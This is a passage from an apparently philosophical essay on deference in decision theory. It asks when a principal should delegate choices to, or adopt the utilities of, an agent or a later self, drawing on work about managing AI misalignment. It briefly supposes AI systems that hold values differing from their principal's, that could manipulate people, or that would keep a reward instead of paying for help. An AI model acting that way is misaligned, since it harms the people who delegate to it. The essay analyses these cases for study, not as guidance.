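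But v doesn't lead to better choices than u from the same options. Once the person has helped, the system would prefer, judging by u, to make the final decision with u and keep the reward. The gain comes from how she reacts to v. If such gains counted in favour of v's valuations, so would a prize for taking a pill that makes Ines prefer solitude. The inequality excludes these gains because it compares v's choice only with the other options in the same decision problem.

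Even here, an agent that follows updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its utility function. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before learning its situation, so it can choose a whole policy at the start, such as paying the reward if the person helps. If she can predict that it will stick to this policy, the agent pays, because the policy is worth 6 by the old function, while keeping the reward is worth 0 because she won't help.

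In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove that such agents can't do strictly better by modifying themselves if how well a policy does depends only on the behaviour it produces, and not on how the agent thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification can then be matched by one that produces the same outward behaviour without it. The assumption is necessary because an environment might otherwise punish agents simply for keeping their original design. They say that an agent trusts its later self when, given the opportunity, it doesn't prefer to modify it. Their framework uses one utility function for all evaluations, so it shows when an agent would be content to leave its later self alone, but not when it would welcome a later self with other values.

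### Utilities that carry information

The case is more interesting if Ines doesn't know what v is. Suppose something in her kitchen has been making her ill, and she thinks it is equally likely to be the mushrooms or the cheese. She values being well at 1 and being ill at 0, and doesn't otherwise mind which of the two foods she eats. She expects that by tomorrow her appetite will have turned against whichever food is to blame, and she will want the other.

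| | Mushrooms are to blame | Cheese is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Eat mushrooms | 0 | 1 |
| Eat cheese | 1 | 0 |
| What tomorrow's appetite selects | cheese | mushrooms |
| Result by her present utilities | 1 | 1 |

If Ines chooses now, either food has an expected utility of 0.5. If she chooses by tomorrow's appetite, she is certain to be well. So by her present utilities, which are based on health, she would rather decide by tomorrow's, even though those are based on flavour. This is consistent with the earlier argument, because in that case Ines knew which option v would select and could have selected it herself. She doesn't know that now, since v depends on which food is making her ill.

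But she wouldn't want to decide by her appetite every time. Suppose a friend has laced the cheese with something harmful and made the mushrooms safe, and tomorrow she will want cheese. Following her appetite would then make her ill. Her appetite is a good guide to supper only because, in ordinary kitchens, the food she wants is also safe to eat.

### Delegating every decision

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, by Daniel Herrmann, Ben Levinstein and colleagues, studies when a principal should delegate every decision to an agent whose credences and utilities may both differ from hers. The principal has credences π and utility function u. The agent's credences P and utilities V can vary with the state of the world, so the principal may be unsure what they are. She is willing to delegate every decision if the inequality at the start of this section, with the agent's choice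 in place of v's, holds for every decision problem.

They prove (Theorem 3.4) that, under certain conditions, the principal is willing to defer to the agent if and only if the agent shares every strict preference between acts that the principal would have on learning the agent's credences and utilities. This must hold for every combination of credences and utilities the agent might have.

The main condition is clarity, which means that the agent is certain of its own credences and utilities. This excludes the modest experts discussed earlier, who doubt whether their own opinions are the expert's. The paper's appendix adds three more conditions:

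- Richness: for any two acts and any event, there is a third act that has the results of the first if the event occurs and the results of the second if it doesn't.
- Stochastic choice: if the agent is indifferent between two acts and picks one, there is another possible state in which it has the same credences and utilities and picks the other.
- Constant acts: there are two consequences, one of which the principal strictly prefers, and for each of them an act that is sure to bring it about.

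Suppose the principal in the proof is Ines and the agent is her later self. Ines is 0.2 confident that her later self will have a particular set of credences and utilities. If she learned that her later self would have them, she would value a 3 points above b. But a later self with those credences and utilities would choose b.

By richness, there are two further acts. Both give Ines a plain supper unless her later self turns out this way, in which case the first gives her the results of a and the second gives her the results of b. By clarity, a later self of this kind is certain that the plain supper is irrelevant, so she chooses the second act, just as she would have chosen b. Any other later self gets the plain supper whichever act she chooses. Delegating this decision therefore lowers Ines's expected utility by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so she shouldn't do it.

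So an agent to whom Ines would delegate everything can't prefer b to a. It can't be indifferent between them either, because by stochastic choice it would then pick b in some state, and she would face the same loss.

The appendix proves only this direction. The other direction needs a further assumption, that the agent's way of breaking ties carries no information about the state. If the agent shares all the strict preferences that Ines would have on learning its credences and utilities, then whatever it chooses is among the best options as she would then see them. But suppose that both she and the agent are indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails, and that the agent somehow always picks the losing side. Although it has exactly the preferences she would have, she shouldn't let it bet for her.

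The theorem also restricts the agent's credences. If the agent considers X more probable than Y, the principal must consider X at least as probable as Y after learning the agent's credences and utilities. This follows from comparing two bets whose payoffs are the two consequences from the last condition. One bet gives the better consequence if X is true and the worse one otherwise, and the other does the same for Y. If the principal considered Y more probable after learning the agent's credences and utilities, she would prefer the bet on Y, and the agent would have to prefer that bet too. Since the agent also prefers the better consequence, it would have to consider Y more probable than X, contradicting the assumption.

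Herrmann and colleagues take their result to show that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. If the agent is known to share the principal's utilities, she only needs to have Total Trust in its credences. If its utilities may differ from hers, it must also want what she would want if she knew its credences and utilities.

### What this means for ultimate preferences

The theorem implies that if Ines would let her later self decide everything, then learning her later self's credences and utilities would give her her later self's preferences between acts. This might seem to support the proposal, because it sounds as though she would have taken on her later self's values.

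Her derived preferences do change, though. In the theorem, they follow from her original utility function u and her updated credences. For example, when she notices that she craves cheese, she concludes that the mushrooms are to blame and prefers the cheese. Throughout, she ranks worlds where she is well above worlds where she is ill. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about a machine that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. If the machine proves the conjecture, it will pursue something new, but it doesn't need to change its utility function, except perhaps to save the memory used by the irrelevant half.

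The food example may look like a change of values because "eating cheese" and "eating mushrooms" leave out what matters to Ines. If the outcomes specify everything she cares about, learning v can't affect how she ranks them. She can then apply the earlier argument about gambles to each utility function her later self might have. Her later self might have to choose between a middling outcome and a gamble between a good outcome and a bad one, with odds that both selves agree on. If her later self doesn't value the middling outcome as Ines does now, some gamble of this kind will lead her later self to choose the worse option by Ines's present utilities.

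The finer the odds of the available gambles, the closer v has to be to a rescaling of u. Suppose u gives the lake 0.6, as before, and v gives it 0.55. A single toss of a fair coin won't reveal the difference, because both functions rank the lake above an even chance of the sea. Four tosses will, because they allow a gamble with a 9/16 chance of the sea. That gamble is worth 0.5625, so v ranks it above the lake and u ranks it below.

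Some differences in ultimate preferences never affect a choice, and the inequality doesn't rule these out. Suppose Ines comes to hope for rain in Peru, so that every world where it rains there tomorrow gains 7 points. She can't affect the weather there, so in any decision she faces, all her options gain 7 points if it rains and none do if it doesn't. She therefore makes the same choices as before, even when betting on the rain. The argument about gambles doesn't apply, because it assumed that any outcome could be offered as a prize, and nobody can offer her rain in Peru.

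Now that she hopes for rain, her ranking of some rainy and dry worlds may have reversed, so her ultimate preferences have changed. By her old utilities, she has nothing to lose from this change, but she would also have nothing to lose from starting to hope for dry weather. A proposal that permits any change she would not lose by will therefore permit both. She would not prefer to decide by either new function, so a proposal that requires such a preference supports neither change.

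### Delegating some decisions

Most people wouldn't let someone else make all their decisions, but they hire financial advisers who charge fees they'd rather not pay, and see doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. Herrmann and colleagues use such examples to argue that delegating to someone with different values can be rational when we consider a limited range of problems or how the agent will do on average.

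One reason is that the agent may know more. In one of their examples, a box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 points, and the principal can open it or leave it shut for 0. Opening it blind is worth 2 on average. Bob can look into another box that is certain to hold a different one of the three values, which rules that value out:

| Value Bob rules out | Average if the box is opened |
|---|---|
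| −5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | −1 |

If Bob had the principal's utilities, he would open the box in the first two cases and leave it shut in the third. That would be worth (5.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3, or about 2.33, so she should let him decide.

But Bob has interests of his own. Half the time, opening the box gives him 4 points more than it gives her, so he opens it whatever he sees, and she gets 2 on average. The rest of the time, opening it gives him 3 points less than it gives her, so he opens it only after ruling out −5, and she gets about 1.83 on average. Overall, she averages about 1.92 if Bob decides, slightly less than the 2 she averages by opening the box herself.

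The paper describes Bob's utility function as hers plus a constant. If that constant were added whether or not he opened the box, it would shift all her utilities equally and not affect his choices. But the paper's calculations add it only when he opens the box, so their values do differ.

A smaller difference would have been harmless. If opening the box gave Bob less than 1 extra point, or took away less than 1.5, he would make the choices the principal would want in all three cases. She would get the full 2.33 even though his utilities differed from hers. They would still disagree about some other boxes.

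In another example, the box is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and the principal values money in proportion to its amount. She would leave the box shut, since opening it blind would lose her $12.50 on average. Bob again rules out one value before deciding. His utility for money is the square root of the amount, with a minus sign for losses, so a loss of $400 counts as −20 and a win of $225 as 15. He opens the box if he has ruled out the −$400, as she would want. But he also opens it if he has ruled out the $25, even though the remaining values average −$25.

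Letting him decide is worth about $23 to her, so she should be willing to pay him up to that much. It would be worth about $29 if he had her utilities, and deciding for herself is worth nothing. The paper recommends delegating even at a fee of $50, but its scoring method subtracts the winnings she passes up by leaving the box shut. If she paid $50, she would lose about $27 on average.

Better information can even eliminate the loss from deciding by different values. In the example of the sea, the lake and home, suppose that a later self who decides by v will learn how each gamble would turn out before she chooses. She will take the gamble when it leads to the sea and the lake when the gamble would have left her at home. If all odds are equally likely, her choices average 0.8 by u, compared with 0.68 if Ines decides by u without the information. Ines would make the same choices by u if she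 had the information herself, because every option would then be a sure outcome, and u and v rank sure outcomes alike.

An agent may also be worth delegating to because of the decision problems it has access to, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. Suppose the principal will encounter one of three equally likely boxes, whose contents average 2, 0 and −1.67. She opens a box unless its average is negative, so she gets 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs, values and rule, but he is equally likely to encounter any of five boxes: the same three and two more that average 2.5 and 5. Delegating to him is worth 1.9 on average, so she would still gain if he kept a point for himself each time.

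If Bob's worst option is better for the principal than her own best option, she should let him choose even if he is trying to harm her. But having more options can also count against an agent, since they include more ways to act against her interests. Herrmann and colleagues, writing about when to hand decisions to AI systems, note that such systems may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated methods of manipulation, and may get into situations that people wouldn't, such as high-stakes automated negotiations.

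### From AI systems to later selves

The mathematics applies to any agent, not just a machine, who will make choices and whose credences and utilities the principal may be unsure of. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that the most popular view in dynamic decision theory, which he shares, is that an agent should treat her future self as she would treat a different agent. He adds that the preferences that matter at the first choice are those she has then. If so, Ines can use her present credences and utilities for π and u, and those of her later self for P and V.

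Theorem 3.4 then applies to her later self under the same conditions. Clarity is a strong condition, since people are often unsure what they want, and the theorem doesn't cover a later self who is unsure of her own values. The simple argument that deciding by a known v can't be better than deciding by u doesn't require clarity. It requires only that Ines can predict what v would select.

The results about limited delegation are harder to apply to a change of utility function. To adapt an example from *Local Trust*, a post on deference, Ines can let her doctor choose her treatment and still choose her own career. But if her utility function changes to v, her later self will use v for all her decisions, whether or not it is suited to them. She can sometimes limit this in advance, for example by signing a long lease now and leaving her later self to choose the furniture. Otherwise, she has to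 estimate which decisions she will face and how good her choices would be overall if she used v.

According to Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I*, research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values change to fit better with those of the society they move to. Suppose Ines is thinking of moving abroad for work. By her present utilities, she might be happy to let her later self choose where to live and which friends to make, because her later self will know the country, but much less happy to let her later self decide how often to visit her parents.

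Ines also can't try the change out first. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal who faces many similar decisions could learn from experience whether to delegate, by sometimes letting the agent decide and sometimes deciding for herself. They think this suits low-stakes decisions better than momentous ones. But even for low-stakes decisions, the principal must keep her own utilities and use them to compare the results. If Ines's utilities change when she moves, she will judge the results by the new ones.

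Finally, an agent's knowledge and opportunities often come together with its values. An AI system may be available only with the utilities its developers gave it, and Ines may be unable to learn how people live abroad without coming to share some of their tastes. By her present utilities, she may prefer the whole package to staying as she is without preferring the new utilities to her old ones. If she could have the same knowledge and opportunities and keep u, she would do at least as well by u, and better if v would ever lead her to a choice that is worse by u. The exception is when the opportunities depend on having v, as they did for the system that could get help only by changing what it wanted.

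## Accepting another utility function as a better guide to value

In theoretical deference about utilities, when Ines learns that an expert, or her own later self, values things by a utility function v, she comes to value them by v herself. This requires more than letting someone choose for her, which she can do without agreeing with them about what is worth choosing.

She may have to decide before she knows what v is. Suppose she is thinking of leaving her office job to become a translator. She values the job at 7 and translating at 5. In ten years she will still value the job at 7, but whichever career she chooses, there is a 70% chance that she will value translating at 10 and a 30% chance that she will value it at 2. If she would adopt either figure on learning it, she should now value translating at the average:

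0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

By that standard her present figure of 5 is too low, and she should leave the job. The general principle is Reflection for utilities:

U(x) = Σ P(her later utility function is v, supposing x) × v(x)

The idea that one should copy an expert's credences can be extended to utilities. Pettigrew derives a principle of this form in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, but only for people who believe that there is a correct utility function.

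The principle compares what she thinks of the same thing at two times. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) defends a related principle, Desire Reflection, because he thinks a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. A note in the paper explains that you can rationally prefer the taste of bananas today while knowing that you will prefer oranges tomorrow, but you can't rationally want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that lunch.

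A lottery case from the blog post *Desire Reflection* shows why the words "supposing x" matter. For $1, Mary can buy a ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, an administrative error still gives her a 1 in 10,000 chance of the prize. She decides to buy. Later she will learn whether she won, but she will have forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether or not she won, she will hope that she didn't buy one, since she would then be a dollar better off. If she is confident that she will buy, she expects that she will later value not buying at about $500 on average, although it is worth only 10 cents to her now.

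The post rejects the averaging form of the principle and defends a conditional form, which says that Mary should value not buying at $1,000 on the supposition that she will later value it at $1,000. But the averages also agree if Mary calculates her later valuation on the supposition that she doesn't buy. She then has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, which makes not buying worth 10 cents. Pettigrew's formulas include this supposition, so the lottery is not an objection to them.

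### Putting two selves on one scale

The figure of 7.6 assumes that Ines's possible later selves measure value on the same scale. One later self values the job at 7 and translating at 2. If we double her figures and subtract 7, the job is still worth 7, but translating is worth −3. This changes only the notation, yet the average for translating falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−3) = 6.1, so Ines should keep her job.

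To choose between 7.6 and 6.1, we would have to know whether the disappointed self prefers the job more strongly than the enthusiastic self prefers translating, and by how much. Neither utility function nor either self's behaviour would reveal this.

One method Pettigrew considers is the zero-one rule, which gives each self's best outcome a value of 1 and her worst a value of 0. If the two careers were the only outcomes, translating would average 0.7 and the job 0.3. But the rule would give the same result even if the enthusiastic self barely cared which career she had and the disappointed self was miserable. Another method is to assume that the two selves agree on the value of each of two outcomes, such as a toothache and a good night's sleep, and use those values to fix the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a thermometer's. This works only if the assumption is right.

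The zero points can matter too. If only becoming a translator would change Ines's values, adding 10 to every value her later selves assign would raise the average for translating but leave the job at 7.

### What Ines could learn from her later self

There is a deeper problem, even if the selves share a scale. Each world already includes what Ines will value in ten years. We can divide the worlds accordingly and give each group the value that Reflection recommends:

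| | Her later self values translating highly | Her later self values it little |
|---|---|---|
| She translates | 10 | 2 |
| She keeps her job | 7 | 7 |

Someone with these utilities values translating at 7.6 before she knows which column she is in, and at 10 if she learns that it's the left one. The table stays the same, and only a derived preference changes. She has wanted all along to do work that she will value, and she has learned that translating would be such work.

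Ines, however, values translating at 5 whatever her later self thinks of it, so both figures in her top row are 5. When she learns that her later self will value translating at 10, she can rule out the right-hand column, but the figure in the left-hand column is still 5. To change it to 10, she would have to revalue worlds that she had already valued with her later self's enthusiasm taken into account, and the news about her later self doesn't explain why she should.

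Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, makes a similar point with the example of a dessert. He wants it when he orders a large dinner, but he won't want it after he has eaten. If he wants the dessert only on condition that he will still want it then, he already prefers a world where he neither wants it then nor gets it to one where he gets it without wanting it. His present and later selves therefore don't disagree about any pair of worlds. Real conflicts arise only from desires without that condition. For example, someone who expects to become illiberal may want immigration policy to stay liberal even after their own views change.

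If Reflection applied directly to worlds, then before learning anything, Ines would have to value each world exactly as her later self in that world values it. She could then keep this utility function forever. She would also have reason to take a pill that made her later self assign the highest utility to whatever happened.

An agent can learn about the value of worlds from her later self's values only if she is uncertain about something besides which world is actual. Most obviously, she could be uncertain about which utility function is correct.

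### A correct utility function

Pettigrew uses "objectivist" for someone who thinks that there is a correct utility function and that people's own utilities are estimates of it. He mentions the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood as defending something like this. For an objectivist, the utility of a world is

U(world) = Σ P(OU is correct) × OU(world)

where OU ranges over the candidates for the correct, or objective, utility function. Suppose there are two candidates. Both value the job at 7, but one values translating at 12 and the other at 0. If Ines's later self is 5/6 confident in the first, she values translating at 10, and if she is only 1/6 confident in it, she values it at 2. Ines now values translating at 5, so her present credence in the first candidate must be 5/12.

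Learning her later self's opinion could now rationally change the value Ines gives to a world without changing what she thinks the world contains. It would do this by changing her credence about which candidate utility function is correct. The value each candidate assigns to each world would stay the same, as it did for Armstrong's agent, who was unsure whether to value cakes or deaths. Someone who holds that utility functions are fixed can therefore say that Ines's utilities for combinations of a world and a correct function are constant, and that her preferences between worlds derive from them.

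One argument for objectivism is that people often talk as if they had discovered what is valuable. Pettigrew imagines a new parent saying that holding the baby taught them the importance of family, and a novelist saying that finishing a book taught her that writing one isn't very worthwhile. Objectivism also explains why a change of values might be an improvement, which is hard to explain if the only standards are the old and new values.

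It would also remove the conflict between deciding by present values and deciding by later ones, under two conditions. The first is Reflection for credences in its averaging form, so that an agent's credences, including those about the correct utility function, are the averages of the ones she may have later. The second is Independence, which means that, supposing she performs a given act, learning which utility function is correct would tell her nothing about the state of the world. Pettigrew proves that if she satisfies both, then for any act a,

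V(a) = Σ P(her later credences are Pᵢ, supposing a) × Vᵢ(a)

V(a) is the expected utility of the act by her present credences, and Vᵢ(a) is its expected utility by the later credences Pᵢ. The theorem holds because the candidates' valuations never change. An act's expected utility is a sum of those valuations, weighted by credences, so if her present credences are averages of her later ones, her present valuation is the average of her later valuations. (The proof also needs her later credences to satisfy Independence.)

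In Ines's case, Reflection requires her credence in the first candidate to be 0.7 × 5/6 + 0.3 × 1/6, or 19/30. Translating is then worth 12 × 19/30 = 7.6. An objectivist who trusted Ines's later self could tell her that she has been underestimating the value of translating, because her credence of 5/12 is too low.

### Lewis's argument that desires aren't beliefs

If utilities are estimates of goodness, desires depend closely on beliefs. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2008) contrast such views with Hume's account of motivation, on which beliefs and desires are very different attitudes. David Lewis defended Hume's account in two papers, the second being *Desire as belief II* (1996). He argued against the thesis that a rational agent's desire for any claim A to be true equals her credence that A would be good.

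We can see the problem by measuring desires from 0 to 1. Suppose Ines is 0.5 confident that she will become a translator and 0.6 confident that this would be good, and treats the two claims as independent. According to the thesis, her desire to become a translator has strength 0.6. Now someone reliable tells her that at least one of the two claims is true. She rules out the worlds where both are false, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Her credence that becoming a translator would be good rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

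But in Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, the desirability of becoming a translator is an average over the worlds in which she becomes one. She has ruled out none of those worlds, and their relative probabilities are unchanged, so the average is still 0.6, although the thesis now requires it to be 0.75.

Lewis's own argument relied on Invariance, the assumption that how desirable a claim is doesn't depend on whether it is true. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2016) shows that this assumption conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory he used. But without assuming Invariance, the paper also refutes every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) says that most critics accept Lewis's argument and try to limit its consequences. Campbell rejects the argument because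 he thinks it depends on an assumption that Lewis's other commitments show to be false.

The most useful reply for deference comes from Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*. He proposes that a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory, and argues that neither side has to accept the thesis Lewis refuted. If translating has a goodness of 1 when it is good and 0 when it isn't, its expected goodness, averaged over the worlds in which Ines translates, is 0.6 both before and after she hears the news. The objectivist's formula also uses an expectation, so Lewis's result doesn't refute it.

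Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, suggest a different solution. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, then "translating would be good" may express one claim before Ines gets the news and another afterwards, and the figures 0.6 and 0.75 needn't conflict. But this would make it harder to justify deferring to a later self, because if Ines and her later self mean different things by "good", the later self can be right without Ines being wrong.

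### How much a correct function would have to settle

Pettigrew rejects objectivism for another reason: he finds it extremely implausible that there are as many facts about value as it requires. He accepts that some things are objectively better than others, since nearly everyone agrees that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But a single correct utility function would also have to settle whether, and by how much, conformity is better than self-direction, a life among books is better than one in nature, and particle physics is better than playing in a band.

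An objectivist could reply that the correct function applies to whole worlds, which include what people like. It might assign equal value to a world where Blandine studies physics and loves it and a world where she plays in a band and loves that, without ranking physics against music. This would reduce the number of surprising facts, but the function would still have to specify exactly how different goods and harms compare. For example, it would have to fix how much Blandine's pleasure in her work is worth relative to her friends' disappointment when she leaves the band.

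Pettigrew says objectivists could be more liberal if they stopped representing a person's values by a single utility function. But the averages above use one utility function for each self, so the objectivist would need a new account of how one self defers to another.

### Which later selves deserve deference

As stated so far, Reflection for utilities does not limit which later selves Ines may defer to. If she knows that someone will drug her coffee tomorrow and make her value only counting blades of grass, the formula requires her to value only that today.

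Pettigrew discusses a similar problem for credences. He imagines that he has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space, but he shouldn't become confident of it now. He therefore considers Weak Reflection, which requires a person to average over her later credences only if she knows that they will be rational and that she will reach them from her present ones by a rational process.

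This excludes the mushrooms, but Pettigrew thinks it still requires too much deference. Franklin can commit himself to giving a tenth of his pension to health charities or to educational ones. He prefers health charities but knows that by the time he retires he will prefer educational ones. He considers both preferences reasonable, as well as the way he will move from one to the other. According to Weak Reflection, an objectivist in his position should already favour the educational charities. Pettigrew sees no reason for this, since Franklin's later values are different but no better informed.

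He makes the same argument about ordinary credences. Suppose the evidence about a stock market crash permits any credence between 0.44 and 0.47. Someone whose credence is 0.45 may know that it will drift to 0.46 over the next two hours, without any new evidence. She can reasonably stay at 0.45 for now.

Learning what someone else thinks may even justify moving to a credence that neither person had. Pettigrew borrows a case from Titelbaum and Kopec in which ten people with the same evidence judge whether a hypothesis is true. Nine are always right and one, who could be anybody, is always wrong. You judge the hypothesis true, so you are 90% confident of it. You then ask one of the others at random, who thinks it is false. Before you asked, the chance that you were in the majority and would pick the one person who disagreed with you was 0.9 × 1/9, or 0.1. The chance that you were the odd one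 out, and so would meet disagreement whomever you asked, was also 0.1. Given the disagreement, these two possibilities are equally likely, so your confidence should fall to 50%. If the other person had agreed with you, it should have risen to 100%, because two people who agree must both be in the majority.

An objectivist can also treat later values as evidence, weighted by how reliably they indicate the correct utility function. The drug would make Ines value counting grass whether or not it was worth doing, so her drugged self's enthusiasm is no evidence that counting grass is worthwhile. But reliability is harder to establish here than it was for the weather forecaster Alice. Ines could compare Alice's forecasts with the days on which it rained, but she has no similar way to check how often her later selves have been right about value.

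Someone who doesn't believe in a correct utility function needs another way to exclude the drugged self. Consistency isn't enough, because a person who cares only about counting grass can satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory. Requiring a rational process of change isn't enough either, because utilities have no generally accepted update rule comparable to conditionalization for beliefs.

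One option is to defer only to the values one would like to have. Pettigrew attributes something close to this to the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. His example is someone who enjoys reality television but would rather be a person who enjoys Handel. On this proposal, he should try to change his tastes to match that wish. The proposal might rule out deferring to the grass counter, whom Ines has no wish to become. But Pettigrew objects that what people want to want often changes along with what they want, so it is unclear whether to use their present wishes or their later ones. He also sees no reason why such wishes should always prevail, since the television viewer could resolve the conflict just as well by giving up his snobbery.

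MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, bases the test on the values a person already has. She can start with any well-ordered preferences, and later preferences are permissible if none of the revisions that led to them worked against the preferences she held at the time. For example, a man who wants to be attractive to women may learn that men with this desire seem unattractive. The desire then gives him a reason to lose it. The drugged coffee fails the test because it would stop Ines from pursuing anything she now cares about.

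But passing MacIntosh's test doesn't make the new values a better guide to what is valuable. The man's reason to change is how other people will respond, as it was for the AI system that could get help only by changing its utility function. The test is also strict about choices like adoption. If a woman's present utilities favour not adopting, and nothing else favours adopting, then choosing to adopt would give her a parent's values through a revision that works against her present ones.

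### Averaging over selves instead of deferring to one

In his own solution, Pettigrew treats Ines's past, present and future selves as members of a group who have different values and need to make a decision together. This doesn't require Ines to decide which of her selves is right.

To explain why he treats values and credences differently, he imagines deciding on behalf of a group. Suppose everyone shares your values but has different credences. You ask for their credences, update your own in response, and then decide. The others might think you should have used theirs, but they can't call you unfair, because you were all trying to find the truth. Now suppose the others have different values, and you treat these merely as information and decide by your own. They could reasonably complain that you had given their values too little weight. He concludes that a person should use her present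 credences but combine the utilities of her different selves.

Bricker had already proposed combining the preferences a person has at different times into a single timeless ranking, as part of an account of what makes a life prudent. He saw that an agent's choices partly determine what her timeless preferences will be, so she can't simply aim to satisfy them as well as possible. She has to compare how well different sets of preferences would be satisfied.

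Combining only the selves' rankings of the options leads to a well-known difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet three conditions that seem reasonable:

- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No member's ranking always determines the group's.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

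Averaging utilities avoids this difficulty by taking into account how strongly each self prefers one option to another, so it needs a common scale for strength of preference as much as Reflection does.

If Ines gives her present and later selves equal weight and leaves out her past ones, translating is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7.6 = 6.3. The job is worth 7 to all of them, so she should keep it. Translating would be worth more than the job only if her later self had more than about 77% of the weight. Her later self has all the weight under Reflection, and none if she judges everything by her present utilities.

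Pettigrew rejects both extremes. In an earlier draft, he writes that if the present self always decides, the person can never break free of her present values unless doing so serves them. But he also rejects a rule that judges each moment of a life only by what the person values at that moment. His character Chinara longs to have written a novel for as long as she is writing it, and will stop caring once it is finished. She would never have the finished novel while she wanted it, so the rule counts against writing it, but Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to write it.

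Averaging lets a later self's values influence a decision without treating them as more accurate. If Ines finds out that her later self will value translating at 10, the equally weighted average rises to 7.5 and she should leave her job. She can do this while still valuing translating at only 5. Averaging also doesn't settle what to do about the drugged coffee. Ines could give the self who counts grass a weight of zero, but she would need a reason from outside the average.

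## Where practical and theoretical deference come apart

Ines can prefer to decide by v without accepting v's valuations. She may expect v to lead her to choose well in the few decisions she has in mind, or having v may benefit her in a way that the resulting choices don't. She can also accept a person's valuations and still refuse to let that person choose for her. Practical and theoretical deference coincide only under demanding conditions, which leave v little room to differ from the utilities she already has.

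### Trusting a valuation's direction but not its size

People can delegate to someone they would disagree with even when both want the same things. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives the example of an underconfident agent whose credence in rain will be 0.6 if it is going to rain and 0.4 if it isn't. The principal should let it decide any bet on rain, although she would disagree with it about some bets once she knew its credence.

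Suppose the principal is 0.5 confident of rain, and a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 50 cents. By her own credence the ticket is worth exactly its price, so she expects to gain nothing by deciding for herself. The agent will buy the ticket only if its credence is 0.6, which it is only if it is going to rain, so delegating is worth 0.5 × 50, or 25 cents. At any price between 40 and 60 cents, she can expect to gain at least 20 cents by delegating. Below 40 cents the agent always buys and above 60 cents it never does, as the principal would have done herself. She should therefore delegate whatever the price.

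Something similar can happen with utilities. Suppose a doctor offers Ines a treatment for her bad back. It is worth 1 to her if it suits her and −1 if it doesn't, and she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Declining is worth 0. She can decide now or wait a month. By then, a trial dose will have shown whether the treatment suits her, but she will also care less about her back, so she will value the treatment at 0.6 if it suits her and −0.6 if it doesn't.

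She doesn't know what the treatment will cost. Let p be its price, in the same units as her utilities, where a negative price means that someone pays her to take it. Money will matter to her as much in a month as it does now. (If it also came to matter only 0.6 times as much, her utilities would merely have been rescaled.)

If Ines decides now, she will take the treatment only at a negative price, which is worth −p to her, and otherwise get 0. If she lets her later self decide, there are three possibilities:

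- If p is above 0.6, her later self will decline whether or not the treatment suits her. Ines would decline now too, so she loses nothing.
- If p is below −0.6, her later self will accept either way, and so would Ines now.
- If p is between −0.6 and 0.6, her later self will accept only if the treatment suits her. This is worth 0.5 × (1 − p), which is more than both −p and 0.

So at every price from −1 to 1, Ines does at least as well by letting her later self choose:

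| Price | Ines decides now | Her later self decides | Ines decides after learning her later self's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If all these prices are equally likely, she averages 0.25 by deciding now and 0.46 by leaving it to her later self.

The last column shows why she still shouldn't accept her later self's valuations. If she learned that her later self valued the treatment at 0.6, she would infer that it suited her and value it at 1. At a price of 0.8 she would buy it, while her later self would refuse. Reflection for utilities would have her value it at 0.6, so she would miss the gain. Its averaging form doesn't reveal the disagreement, since the average of 0.6 and −0.6 is 0, which is also the value she now assigns to the treatment.

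Her later self's exact figures hardly matter. At prices from −1 to 1, any positive number for a suitable treatment and any negative number for an unsuitable one would have been good enough. A later self who valued a suitable treatment at 50 would buy it at every price in that range, and so would Ines if she knew it suited her. Ines's preference for delegating shows only that she trusts her later self to tell good treatments from bad ones.

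We also can't tell from these choices whether Ines's values have changed. Suppose her later self kept her present utilities but was only 80% sure of the right answer about whether the treatment suits her. She would value a treatment that suited her at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and one that didn't at −0.6. At every price, she would make the same decision as the later self who knows the answer and cares less.

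The difference matters when there are other offers. Suppose the treatment costs 0.8, but the clinic will withdraw its offer if the treatment doesn't suit her. Accepting is now worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to Ines, because she will pay only for a treatment that suits her. Her later self would refuse, so Ines should make this decision herself.

### Being paid to want poison

A utility function can also be worth having for reasons unrelated to how well it guides choices. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Suppose someone offers to pay Ines a million dollars tonight if she intends by then to drink a poison tomorrow that will make her sick for a while. She can keep the money even if she never drinks the poison.

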